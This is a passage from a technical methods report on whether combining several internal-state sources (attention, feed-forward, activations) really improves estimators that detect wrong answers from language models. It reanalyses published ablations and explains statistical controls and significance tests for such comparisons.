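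Attention weights take much more memory because every head has a weight for every pair of tokens. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 500 million weights, or 1 gigabyte. A text of 4,000 tokens produces 16 gigabytes, and software that stores the full square table, including the empty half for later tokens, needs twice that. Fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention never write this table to memory, so a detector that needs the weights has to use a slower implementation or recalculate them.

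Computing the statistics layer by layer and discarding each layer's attention weights before moving on saves memory but not the extra time. For long documents, attention states or head outputs take less memory, since their size grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically.

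## Separating the source from the estimator

Adding a second source gives an estimator more weights to train, and may also make it learn faster or suit its training settings better. These changes can raise or lower its score even if the new source contains no useful signal. An ablation table shows only the combined effect, so researchers need further experiments to measure how much of a gain comes from the source itself.

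### The training loss in InternalInspector

Beigi and colleagues ran a separate ablation that kept all three sources but removed the contrastive term from the training loss. This term acts on z, the short vector into which the network condenses an answer's internal states:

L = −Σ log [ exp(z · z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z · z⁻/τ) ]

The outer sum runs over the training answers. For each one, z⁺ is the vector of another answer with the same mark, and the inner sum runs over the vectors z⁻ of several answers with the opposite mark. The dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. The loss falls when right answers have vectors similar to those of other right answers and different from those of wrong ones. The full training loss adds this term to the usual penalty for wrong predictions.

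The contrastive term uses no extra labels, but it gets more training signal out of the existing ones. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the network can learn to separate the right answer from the wrong one in a million pairs.

The next table compares the accuracy lost by removing this term with the accuracy lost by removing sources.

| Dataset | Full set | Best single source | Full set without contrastive term | SAPLMA |
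|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.703 | 0.627 | 0.596 |
| MMLU | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.575 |
| BoolQ | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.591 |
| SQuAD | 0.807 | 0.728 | 0.660 | 0.617 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.791 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.609 |

Removing the term lowers the full set's score by 12 to 19 points, while keeping the term but using only the best single source lowers it by 5 to 13. On every dataset, the full set without the term scores lower than the best single source with it. Without the term, the full set beats SAPLMA, which uses one final-layer vector and a simpler network, by only 0.6 to 4.3 points, and its average calibration error is slightly worse (0.157 versus 0.152). With the transformer encoder, removing the term also lowers the score, by 7 to 25 points.

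Neither ablation tests a single source without the contrastive term. If removing the term lowered the best single source's average accuracy as much as it lowers the full set's, that accuracy would fall from 0.697 to about 0.53. That seems too low, because SAPLMA averages 0.599 without the term. The full set's lead over one source is therefore probably smaller without the term than the 9.3 points it averages with it. Perhaps the network can use three sources well only when the loss pushes right and wrong answers apart.

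The term made less difference on Mistral 7B, where removing it lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Without it, the full set still beat SAPLMA by 7 to 12 points on five datasets. On SQuAD the gap was 20 points, but SAPLMA's accuracy there was only 41.5%, worse than giving every answer the more common label. The GPT-2 XL results are hard to interpret because the full set's accuracy is below 50% on five of the six datasets.

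Beigi and colleagues don't say how they adapted ResNet-18, which normally takes three channels, to a single source. They could have changed its first layer to accept one channel, filled the other two with zeros, or copied the source into all three. They also give only one learning rate and one dropout rate for the classifier. If they chose them using the full set of sources, these rates may not have suited the single-source estimators.

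### How TriLens works

TriLens, the method of Yang and colleagues, comes with more checks of this kind than InternalInspector does. It runs each attention, feed-forward and activation state through the model's own output step (the final normalisation and the output matrix) and keeps only the entropy of the resulting token probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log p

If the vocabulary had four tokens, equal probabilities would give an entropy of 1.39. Putting 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others would give 0.17. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its highest possible entropy is about 11.8.

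Yang and colleagues treat the entropy of a single sublayer's output as a measure of how strongly that sublayer favors particular tokens. The output isn't a complete prediction of the next token, and they don't claim that it is. If the attention output strongly favors "Paris" and the feed-forward output strongly favors "Lyon", their sum may be split between the two and have a high entropy. The sum can also have a high entropy because both outputs are vague. The activation entropy may be the same in both cases, but the separate entropies are low in the first case and high in the second.

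The estimator receives three entropies from each layer of the language model, or 96 numbers for Llama-3-8B. The researchers train both a logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. Going from one entropy per layer to three triples the number of weights in the neural network's first layer and makes the whole network 52% to 69% larger, depending on the language model.

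Each of the four datasets has 10,000 examples, half of them marked correct. The researchers use 80% for training and 20% for testing, and average every score over five seeds. The table shows AUROC for the neural estimator and gives leads in points, where one point is 0.01 AUROC.

| Model and dataset | Activation alone | Better pair | All three | Lead over activation | Lead over better pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
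| Gemma-2, HaluEval | 0.8793 | 0.9123 | 0.9277 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2, SQuAD2.0 | 0.8905 | 0.9165 | 0.9270 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2, HotpotQA | 0.8741 | 0.9264 | 0.9433 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2, TriviaQA | 0.8518 | 0.9013 | 0.9106 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, HaluEval | 0.8480 | 0.8950 | 0.9053 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5, SQuAD2.0 | 0.8876 | 0.9006 | 0.9061 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 0.8877 | 0.9138 | 0.9242 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
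| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.7632 | 0.7981 | 0.8103 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3, HaluEval | 0.8708 | 0.9008 | 0.9136 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3, SQuAD2.0 | 0.8981 | 0.9132 | 0.9169 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3, HotpotQA | 0.9119 | 0.9368 | 0.9425 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3, TriviaQA | 0.8538 | 0.8783 | 0.8861 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Combining all three entropies beats activation entropy alone by 4.1 points on average. The better pair gains 3.1 points, and adding the third entropy gains another 1.0.

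Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement, an average of 12.1 points over ICR Probe. That earlier estimator takes one number per layer and has the same hidden layers. But activation entropy alone, also with one number per layer, beats ICR Probe by an average of 8.0 points. About two thirds of the 12.1-point improvement therefore comes from replacing one single-source measurement with another, and only a third from adding sources.

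### Copying the same source

To test whether a larger input helps by itself, the researchers gave each estimator three copies of the activation entropies, which match the full set in size but contain no information beyond a single copy. The copies changed the logistic regression's AUROC by no more than 0.0001 in any of the twelve cases. They improved the neural estimator in all twelve, by 1.2 points on average and by 2.8 for Llama-3 on SQuAD2.0.

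The copies probably help the neural network by making it learn faster. With three copies of an input, each unit in the first layer multiplies that input by the sum of three weights. A training step that moves each weight by 0.01 moves the sum by 0.03, which is similar to raising the learning rate in that layer. This can help a network that hasn't finished learning after a fixed number of passes through the data.

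Logistic regression has one best solution, which the training procedure finds at any reasonable speed. Copying an input only weakens the penalty on large weights. The squared penalty for a total weight of w is w² on one input, but w²/3 if the weight is split evenly over three copies. With 8,000 training examples and fewer than 130 inputs, the penalty makes little difference.

In this experiment, combining all three entropies beats using a single copy of the activation entropies by 5.2 points on average with the neural estimator. Copying the activation entropies, without adding a new source, gives 1.2 of those points, or nearly a quarter. The share varies a lot between cases. Copying gives 2.8 of the 3.5 points for Llama-3 on SQuAD2.0, but 2.2 of the 10.9 for Gemma-2 on HotpotQA.

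The logistic regression provides cleaner evidence, because copying the input doesn't affect it. Adding the attention and feed-forward entropies raises its AUROC in all twelve cases, by 6.4 points on average. But a linear estimator can also gain from a source that only restates the activation entropies in a more convenient form, which a neural network could compute from the original entropies. The neural estimator's average lead of 4.0 points over the copied input suggests that convenience doesn't fully explain the gain, at least for networks trained this way.

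The copying result also weakens the case for the third source. Adding that source improved on the better pair by an average of 1.0 point, no more than the neural estimator gained from copies. The comparison is rough because the copies tripled the input, while the third source increased it by only half. Yang and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would be to add a copy of one source to each pair.

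### Keeping the input the same size

Another way to control for size is to compress the full set to the size of a single source. The researchers tried four compressions: the mean, minimum and maximum of the three entropies at each layer, and PCA on all the entropies together, fitted on the training data only. The table shows the neural estimator's AUROC averaged over the twelve cases, where L is the number of layers.

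| Input | Size of input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation entropies | L | 0.817 |
| Activation entropies, copied three times | 3L | 0.829 |
| Largest of the three entropies | L | 0.763 |
| Smallest of the three entropies | L | 0.798 |
| Mean of the three entropies | L | 0.811 |
| All three entropies, compressed with PCA | L | 0.853 |
| All three entropies | 3L | 0.869 |

The PCA version scores 3.6 points higher than the activation entropies on average, about 70% of the full set's lead. It scores higher in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is again Llama-3 on SQuAD2.0, where it is 0.07 points lower. The two estimators have the same number of weights, so size can't explain the gain in the other eleven.

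But besides changing the number of inputs, PCA makes them uncorrelated over the training data. This can make a network easier to train, especially when neighbouring layers have similar entropies. A fairer test would also apply PCA to the activation entropies, keeping all L components so that PCA only rearranges the information in them. Yang and colleagues don't report this test.

The other three compressions are poor controls because they discard the distinctions that TriLens depends on. Keeping only the smallest of three entropies, for example, removes the information about which source it came from, so the same number could mean different things at the same layer. This is why these versions score lower than activation entropy on average, and their low scores therefore don't show that a larger input is unimportant.

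Another comparison varied which vectors were converted into entropies. One version paired the activation entropy with the entropy of the sum a(l) + m(l), which is everything the layer adds to the residual stream. Its neural AUROC averaged 0.850, so this pair provides 3.3 points of the full set's 5.2-point gain. Separating the attention and feed-forward outputs adds the remaining 1.9 points, but it also increases the number of inputs from 2L to 3L, so this step again changes both the input size and the source.

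### Additions that hardly help

Yang and colleagues tested TriLens with two added features that largely repeat its existing inputs. If any extra input improved the neural estimator, these features should improve it too.

One feature uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the attention and feed-forward distributions at the same layer disagree. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Adding it for every layer increases the input by a third but raises AUROC by only 0.14 points on average, with the largest gain, 0.6 points, for Llama-3 on HaluEval. Disagreement between sublayers partly motivated TriLens, but the entropies seem to capture most of its information about correctness.

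The other feature, adapted from a text-generation method called DoLa, is the same divergence between each layer's activation distribution and the final layer's. Adding it raises the neural estimator's score by an average of 0.07 points over four datasets, though the score falls slightly on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. These results probably cover only Llama-3, since most of the TriLens scores in the comparison match the Llama-3 scores elsewhere in the paper. On TriviaQA, the feature alone scores 0.868, higher than the 0.854 for Llama-3's activation entropies, but adding it to the three entropies doesn't improve the score.

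These results make the copying problem somewhat less worrying, because extra inputs don't always raise the neural estimator's score. But they don't rule the problem out, because an estimator that already has three inputs per layer may gain less from faster learning than one that starts with a single input per layer.

### Gaps in the TriLens evidence

The best single source is unknown because there are no scores for attention or feed-forward entropies alone. Activation entropy might not be the best, so the full set's average lead over the best single source is at most 4.1 points. If each pair does at least as well as its members and no untested source beats the better pair, the lead is at least 1.0 point. That is a wide range for deciding whether the extra sources are worthwhile. There is also no score for attention and feed-forward entropies combined without activation entropy.

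The same inputs also have different scores in different parts of the paper, which is more puzzling. In the main ablation, the neural estimator averages 0.868 with activation entropies and 0.909 with all three sources. In the copying and compression experiments, the corresponding averages are 0.817 and 0.869. Yang and colleagues describe the network and protocol as the same in both places and don't explain the difference.

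The score for activation entropy alone differs by 5.1 points between the main ablation and the controls, which is more than the full set's 4.1-point lead in the main ablation. Activation entropy alone scores about as high in the main ablation as all three entropies together do in the controls. Scores can still be compared within either set of results, but not between them.

The linear results suggest that the network in the controls was poorly trained. With all three entropies, logistic regression averages 0.878, which is 3.2 points below the network in the main ablation but 0.9 points above the network in the controls. Copied inputs would help a poorly trained network most, so copying might give less than 1.2 points with the network in the main ablation, but the main ablation has no copied-input result to check this.

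It is also unclear whose answers TriLens assesses. Yang and colleagues obtain all the internal states by teacher forcing, in which a language model reads a given answer instead of writing its own. The model may still have written that answer earlier. But they use the correct and incorrect labels that come with HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, which implies that the examples come from those datasets too. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention a fixed preprocessing procedure but don't describe it.

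Recognising a wrong answer in supplied text is a different task from estimating confidence in the model's own answer. Entropy may be high because the supplied answer conflicts with a correct answer stored in the model. Yang and colleagues describe this possibility, in which the feed-forward sublayers recall the right token while the text forces a wrong one. There may be no such conflict when a model writes its own wrong answer. Supplied wrong answers can also differ from correct ones in length or style, and an estimator could learn those differences instead of correctness.

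TriLens therefore provides stronger evidence that different sources complement each other when judging given answers than when estimating a model's confidence in its own answers. The work may still change, since Yang and colleagues list it on their project page as a submission to EMNLP, a language processing conference.

### Controls for a new comparison

A developer can also replace the second source with noise, which keeps the estimator the same size but removes that source's signal. A good way to do this is to shuffle the source's vectors among the training answers, and separately among the test answers, before training. The values then stay realistic but are unrelated to the answers they are paired with.

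Replacing the second source with noise gives a misleading baseline for measuring the gain, because noise makes learning harder. In the earlier calculation with 100 numbers per source and 1,000 labelled answers, source A alone reached an AUROC of 0.771 and both sources reached 0.786. By the same formula, A with 100 noise inputs would reach only 0.749. Against that baseline the second source would seem to add 3.7 points, but it adds only 1.5 to A alone. Comparing with noise helps show whether the estimator uses the second source's signal at all, but whether the source is worth adding depends on the comparison with A alone.

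Tuning can also make the comparison unfair. TriLens uses the same training settings, taken from ICR Probe, for every configuration, but identical settings can suit one input size better than another. Trying more settings for one estimator than for another is also unfair. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point across ten equally plausible settings, the best of the ten would be about 1.5 points above the average, so an estimator tested with all ten would have an advantage of about 1.5 points over one tested with a single setting.

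Tuning every configuration equally takes little compute for an estimator with 96 inputs but a lot for InternalInspector. Testing ten settings for each of the seven configurations takes 70 training runs, and repeating each chosen version with five seeds takes another 35. Each InternalInspector run takes up to four hours on two A100 processors, so all 105 could take 420 hours, or more than 17 days, for a single dataset. A developer with less computing time could compare only the full set, the best pair and each single source.

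A comparison of sources should include these controls:

- Copied input: repeat the best single source until its input is as large as the full set's. If the copies score higher on validation data, use them as the baseline. To test a third source, pad the best pair in the same way.
- Noise input: shuffle the added source among the answers and retrain. If the score hardly changes, the estimator was not using that source's signal.
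- Equal dimension: compress the full set and the single source to the same number of inputs with the same method, fitted on the training answers only.
- Equal tuning budget: try the same number of settings for every configuration and choose among them on validation data.
- Linear and neural estimators: run the comparison with both. A gain that appears only with the linear one may come from a more convenient form of the same information, and a gain that appears only with the neural one may come from how the network trains or from a relationship between sources that a linear estimator can't use.

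## Deciding whether a difference is real

Even if two estimators are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance. The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on the number of test questions, the randomness of training and the number of comparisons. A gap can also be repeatable but misleading if the correctness labels used for testing are biased toward one source.

### How many questions the gap represents

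OpenBookQA's official test set has 500 questions. On a set of that size, the two-point gap in InternalInspector's ablation table between attention states alone (0.707) and attention with activation states (0.727) is ten questions.

However, a single run on those 500 questions can't have produced the seven OpenBookQA scores in the table. Accuracy on 500 questions is always a multiple of 0.002, so its third decimal is even, but all seven scores end in an odd digit. Beigi and colleagues either tested on a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

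The sizes of most of their other test sets are also unclear. TriviaQA, SQuAD, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA have official test sets with hidden labels, so researchers usually test on the public development set or hold back some training questions. The development sets range from 1,221 questions for CommonsenseQA to more than 10,000 for SQuAD, so a two-point gap would be much stronger evidence of a real difference on SQuAD's than on CommonsenseQA's.

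Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 0.727 on 500 questions this is 0.020, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.77.

Small test sets can also hide real signals. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods, and all scored AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Their test set had only 100 responses, 20% of the 500 they used. With about 31 responses in one class and 69 in the other, random guessing produces AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. A method with a true AUROC of 0.60 would pass a significance test only about one time in three. Their result is therefore weak evidence that internal states carry no signal on RAGTruth.

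### Comparing answers one by one

Two estimators tested on the same questions tend to make errors on the same ones. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the questions on which exactly one estimator correctly classifies the model's answer as right or wrong. If the estimators are equally accurate, each should be correct on about half of these questions.

Suppose the estimator with both sources is right on 35 of the 60 questions where the two estimators disagree, and the one with attention alone is right on the other 25. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in 60 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.25, so chance would often produce such a gap. The next table shows three ways to get the same ten-question gap.

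| Only the pair is correct | Only attention is correct | Gap on 500 questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 0.04 |
| 35 | 25 | 2 points | 0.25 |
| 60 | 50 | 2 points | 0.39 |

The two accuracies alone can't tell a reader which row applies, so researchers should publish the disagreement counts or the individual predictions.

Miller's similar test subtracts the two scores on each question and calculates the standard error of the differences. In the middle row, that standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a confidence interval from −1.0 to +5.0 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to −3.6 to +7.6. With disagreements on 12% of the questions, as in that row, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap would require about 2,350 questions.

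Some gaps are large enough to be significant no matter how often the estimators disagree. On OpenBookQA, the full set beats attention alone by 8.4 points, or 42 questions in 500. The test is weakest when the estimators disagree as often as their accuracies allow, which here means 146 wins for the full set and 104 for attention. Even then, the p-value is about 0.01. In the same worst case, the full set's lead over the best single source is significant with about 900 questions on TriviaQA and fewer than 300 on each of the other datasets. Sampling noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for these leads, unless the test sets were very small. It could easily explain the smaller gaps between pairs and single sources.

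### A paired bootstrap for AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of answers, so it isn't an average of separate question scores and McNemar's test doesn't apply. A paired bootstrap does. Give each question a row with its mark and both estimators' confidences. Then:

1. Draw as many rows as there are questions, with replacement, so some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both AUROCs on this draw and subtract one from the other.
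3. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Suppose two estimators have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 on the same 250 right and 250 wrong answers. Under the normal model used earlier for combining two scores, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.019. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8 across samples of questions, the interval for their difference runs from about −0.004 to 0.044. Testing the estimators on separately drawn questions would remove this correlation and widen the interval to about −0.03 to 0.07.

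The standard error of an AUROC depends on the balance of right and wrong answers as well as the total number. For an AUROC of 0.80 on 500 answers, the standard error rises from 0.019 with an even split to 0.024 with 100 right and 400 wrong.

Both tests assume independent questions, but SQuAD has several questions about each passage. If an estimator handles a passage badly, it may fail on all the questions about it. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP, another reading dataset, so its 9,622 questions provided about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for the grouping by drawing whole passages instead of single questions.

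### Seeds and questions

Training an estimator again with a new seed changes its starting weights and the order of its examples, so its scores vary even on the same questions. Testing on new questions adds a separate kind of variation. If S seeds share one test set, the variance of the average gap is roughly

variance due to questions + (variance due to seeds)/S

Suppose two estimators differ by two points, with a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of questions and a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. With five seeds, the standard error from seeds is only 0.45 points, but the total is still 1.57. A t-test on the five gaps accounts only for the seeds and gives a p-value of about 0.01. Including the questions raises it to about 0.2. The t-test therefore shows that the gap would probably recur with new seeds on the same questions, but not that it would recur on new questions.

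The reverse mistake is to bootstrap only the questions, using one trained estimator per configuration. This leaves out training noise, which could be large for a network like InternalInspector's. A better bootstrap resamples both questions and training seeds each time, then averages each configuration's score over the drawn seeds before subtracting one from the other.

In the TriLens results, the random seed and the choice of test questions cause similar amounts of variation. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.006, while an AUROC of 0.90 on the 2,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.007 from the choice of questions alone. Much of this sampling error cancels when comparing configurations, because they were tested on the same questions, but calculating how much requires the individual predictions.

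Readers can interpret error bars only if they know what the bars show. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), researchers should state what variation their error bars capture, such as the split or the initialisation, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. With five seeds, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so readers who confuse the two will misjudge the evidence.

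### Choosing a winner after the test

Seven configurations allow 21 pairwise comparisons on each dataset, or 126 on six datasets. If none of the differences were real, about six would still have p-values below 0.05. Researchers usually try more candidates than they publish. For example, testing seven configurations at 32 layers with four ways of joining sources gives 896 candidates. If all were equally good and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would appear about 3.2 points above its true level. Neighbouring layers have correlated scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed many reported gains.

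The remedy is to choose the sources, layers and combination method on validation data, then score the chosen estimator once on the test set. The best single source should be chosen and scored the same way. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their estimators' settings before looking at the test splits of RAGTruth and HaluBench, two of their datasets, and used the same relative layer depths for all twelve language models.

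Some studies need several comparisons, such as the full set of sources against each single source. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first comparison is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

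Researchers also count wins across datasets. In InternalInspector's table, the full set of sources beats the best single source on all six datasets. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, the probability of one side winning all six would be 0.03. Picking the best single source for the comparison favored the single source, so this selection didn't produce the full set's wins.

When a method wins on some datasets and loses on others, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the size of each gap as well as its direction. Combining the feed-forward and attention sources beats the best single source by 0.8, 5.8, 5.8, 4.3 and 1.2 points on five datasets and trails it by 0.9 on BoolQ. The loss is the second smallest of the six gaps, so it has rank 2. Only three of the 64 possible patterns of wins and losses give the losses a total rank of 2 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 6/64, or 0.09. These results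 don't establish that the combination is generally better.

Counts of wins are strong evidence only if the cases are independent. TriLens did better with three sources than with two in all twelve cases, which would give a p-value of 0.0005 if the cases were independent. But they come from three language models tested on four datasets. If results on the same dataset tend to agree, the evidence may be closer to four wins out of four, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

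### What accuracy is worth without any source

The InternalInspector paper doesn't report how often the model's answers were right, so published figures for Llama-2-7B are the nearest available baseline. Meta reported that Llama-2-7B answered 77.4% of BoolQ questions correctly. If the answers in the paper were right equally often, always predicting "right" would score 0.774. Only InternalInspector's full set of sources scored higher, at 0.812, while the best single source scored 0.693.

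Meta's figure probably doesn't apply to Beigi and colleagues' answers, since prompts, marking rules and question splits all change a model's accuracy. If 77% of the answers were right, an estimator trained on them would normally learn at least to predict "right" most of the time, but the estimator using only attention states scored 0.592 on BoolQ. This suggests that between roughly 41% and 59% of the answers were right, or that the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers.

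In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested an estimator that judges whether each object named in an image caption is in the image. They replaced groups of the estimator's inputs with random noise and measured both accuracy and AUROC.

| Inputs that keep their real values | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| All except attention weights | 0.844 | 0.828 |
| Attention weights and output confidence only | 0.881 | 0.921 |
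| None | 0.846 | 0.501 |

An estimator with no useful inputs would still be 84.6% accurate, because most of the named objects are in the images. The estimator without attention weights is slightly less accurate than that, but its AUROC of 0.828 shows that its remaining inputs separate real objects from invented ones fairly well. Judging by accuracy alone would make attention seem to provide the whole signal.

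A paper that reports how accurately a method labels answers as right or wrong should also report the share of right answers and the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and on wrong answers, which is always 0.5 for a method that gives every answer the same label.

### A better ranking with worse calibration

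AUROC measures only ranking, so a higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Adding a second source can help an estimator rank answers but also make it overconfident, because the extra weights can overfit.

Zohrabi and colleagues trained one part of their estimator twice, once on the natural mix of objects and once on a balanced mix. When tested on the natural mix, the two versions had nearly the same AUROC (0.922 and 0.923), but the balanced version was less accurate (0.872 against 0.898). Balanced training barely changed the ranking but shifted the confidences relative to the threshold. Similarly, InternalInspector's transformer encoder was more accurate than the convolutional one on BoolQ but had a higher calibration error, 0.099 against 0.083.

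Expected calibration error is also biased upward on small test sets. In each bin, the share of right answers differs from the average confidence by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error, whatever its direction. For a perfectly calibrated estimator, the average gap in a bin of n answers with confidence near p is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Sampling error alone gives an ECE of about 0.044 with 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins, and 0.014 with 5,000 answers. InternalInspector's reported values of 0.051 to 0.098 could therefore include a lot of sampling error if its test sets were small. It is also unfair to compare an ECE from 500 answers with one from 5,000.

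Before comparing estimators on AUROC and ECE, a developer can rescale each one's confidences on validation data, for example by temperature scaling. This removes calibration differences that one extra parameter can fix. The developer can then use the same bootstrap draws to compute confidence intervals for the differences in AUROC and ECE. If a second source raises AUROC but leaves ECE unchanged after rescaling, it helps someone who wants to review the least reliable answers first, but it is less useful to someone who needs a stated confidence of 0.9 to mean that about 90% of such answers are correct.

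### When the marks favor one source

All these tests treat the marks as correct. Random marking errors that have nothing to do with the estimator make every estimator look worse. If half the answers are right and the marking rule flips a share e of the marks at random, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(AUROC − 0.5)

Flipping 10% of the marks lowers one estimator's score from 0.80 to 0.74 and the other's from 0.82 to 0.756. The better estimator still scores higher, but by 0.016 instead of 0.020.

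Errors that depend on something the estimator can detect are more harmful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that they systematically distort AUROC, so collecting more questions doesn't remove the distortion. The paper's main example is answer length.

Answer length can create an apparent gain when the marking rule is biased against long answers. Suppose half of all answers are right, 10% are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The rule marks every long answer as wrong but marks short answers accurately. Source A has a true AUROC of 0.80, and source B contains only the answer's length. An estimator trained on these marks with both sources learns to give long answers the lowest confidence.

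| Inputs | AUROC against the faulty marks | AUROC against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| Sources A and B | 0.836 | 0.746 |

Adding the second source makes the estimator worse by 0.054, even though the measured change is a gain of 0.063. On a large enough test set, that measured gain would be significant under a bootstrap, and it would recur with every seed.

Some automatic marking rules mark long answers wrong even when they are correct. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference answer, and researchers often mark an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, even when correct. They then scored existing hallucination detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L marks and once with marks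 from GPT-4o-mini.

Changing how answers were marked could reverse which detector scored higher. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, a detector based on how widely the internal states spread had an AUROC of 0.825 with ROUGE-L marks. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.778. With the language model's marks, the first detector fell to 0.632 and semantic entropy to 0.742. The largest drop in the study was for a detector based on Mistral's word probabilities, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

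These detectors need no training on marked answers. Estimators trained on the faulty marks are probably more exposed to the problem.

Length also carries some real information. Even when GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. For Mistral, this beat a more complex detector that uses internal states, which scored 0.694. On other models and datasets, Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the methods once a language model did the marking. A developer can't tell from either result how much length matters on a new task, but can easily test a detector that uses only length.

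Both groups recommend using a language model to mark answers, after checking its marks against people's. Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 answers, and the language model's marks agreed with the human judgments far better than ROUGE-L's did. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so it doesn't show either method's error rate on ordinary answers. A developer can mark the test answers with two different rules and check whether the second source helps under both.

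Position in the text can mislead in a similar way. In the captions Zohrabi and colleagues studied, attention to the image was higher on average for real objects than for invented ones. But at most positions, it was as high or higher for the invented objects. Real objects tended to appear earlier, where attention to the image was higher for both kinds. In tests on unusual cases, with invented objects near the start and real ones near the end, an ordinary estimator was right 52.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers' method, which models position separately, was right 62.3% of the time.

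Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how well wording alone separates hallucinated answers from reference answers when a dataset supplies them. Their detector compares the words in the two sets of answers and uses no internal states. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the benchmarks in the TriLens study, but only about 0.50 on two collections of freely written answers. They argue that an internal-state method with a similar score on HaluEval is detecting the same differences in wording, but the scores alone don't show this, because two different signals can rank answers equally well. A more direct test is to add length, position and simple word features to both the single-source and combined estimators, retrain them, and measure again how much the combined one improves on the other.

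## Checking the gain on other models, languages and datasets

Even a gain that passes every test on one set of questions can disappear with another language model, dataset or language. In CrossHallu, Alansari and colleagues tested all seven combinations of three sources on six language models, in English and Arabic. None of the three is a feed-forward source, so the CrossHallu results complement InternalInspector's but don't replicate them.

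### Training and testing on the same dataset

CrossHallu summarises each source instead of using full vectors. For both hidden states and attention weights, it takes every second layer and measures how much the values change from one selected layer to the next, which gives 30 numbers per source for a model with 32 layers. The third source summarises the token probabilities, for example by how erratically the top probability moves from word to word. A small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units then uses these summaries to predict whether the answer is wrong.

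The questions come from TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, an Arabic set that also covers Arab culture, religion and mathematics. The translation keeps 772 questions, 193 of them for testing. The paper gives 597 for training, which is probably a typo for the remaining 579. HalluScore has 621 training and 206 test questions. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91.1% of a sample of 180. It had to mark "I don't know" as correct, so high confidence here means that an answer contains no falsehood.

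The next table lists the best single source for each model and dataset and the full set's lead over it in AUROC points, averaged over six seeds.

| Model | TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | Hidden states, −1.1 | Probabilities, −1.7 | Attention, +3.3 |
| SILMA-9B | Attention, 0.0 | Attention, +2.0 | Probabilities, −0.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | Attention, −0.2 | Hidden states, +4.0 | Hidden states, −9.7 |
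| Ministral-8B | Probabilities, +1.3 | Hidden states, +1.1 | Hidden states, +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attention, +0.3 | Attention, +2.5 | Attention, +5.9 |
| Aya-23-8B | Hidden states, +2.8 | Hidden states, +4.4 | Hidden states, +8.2 |

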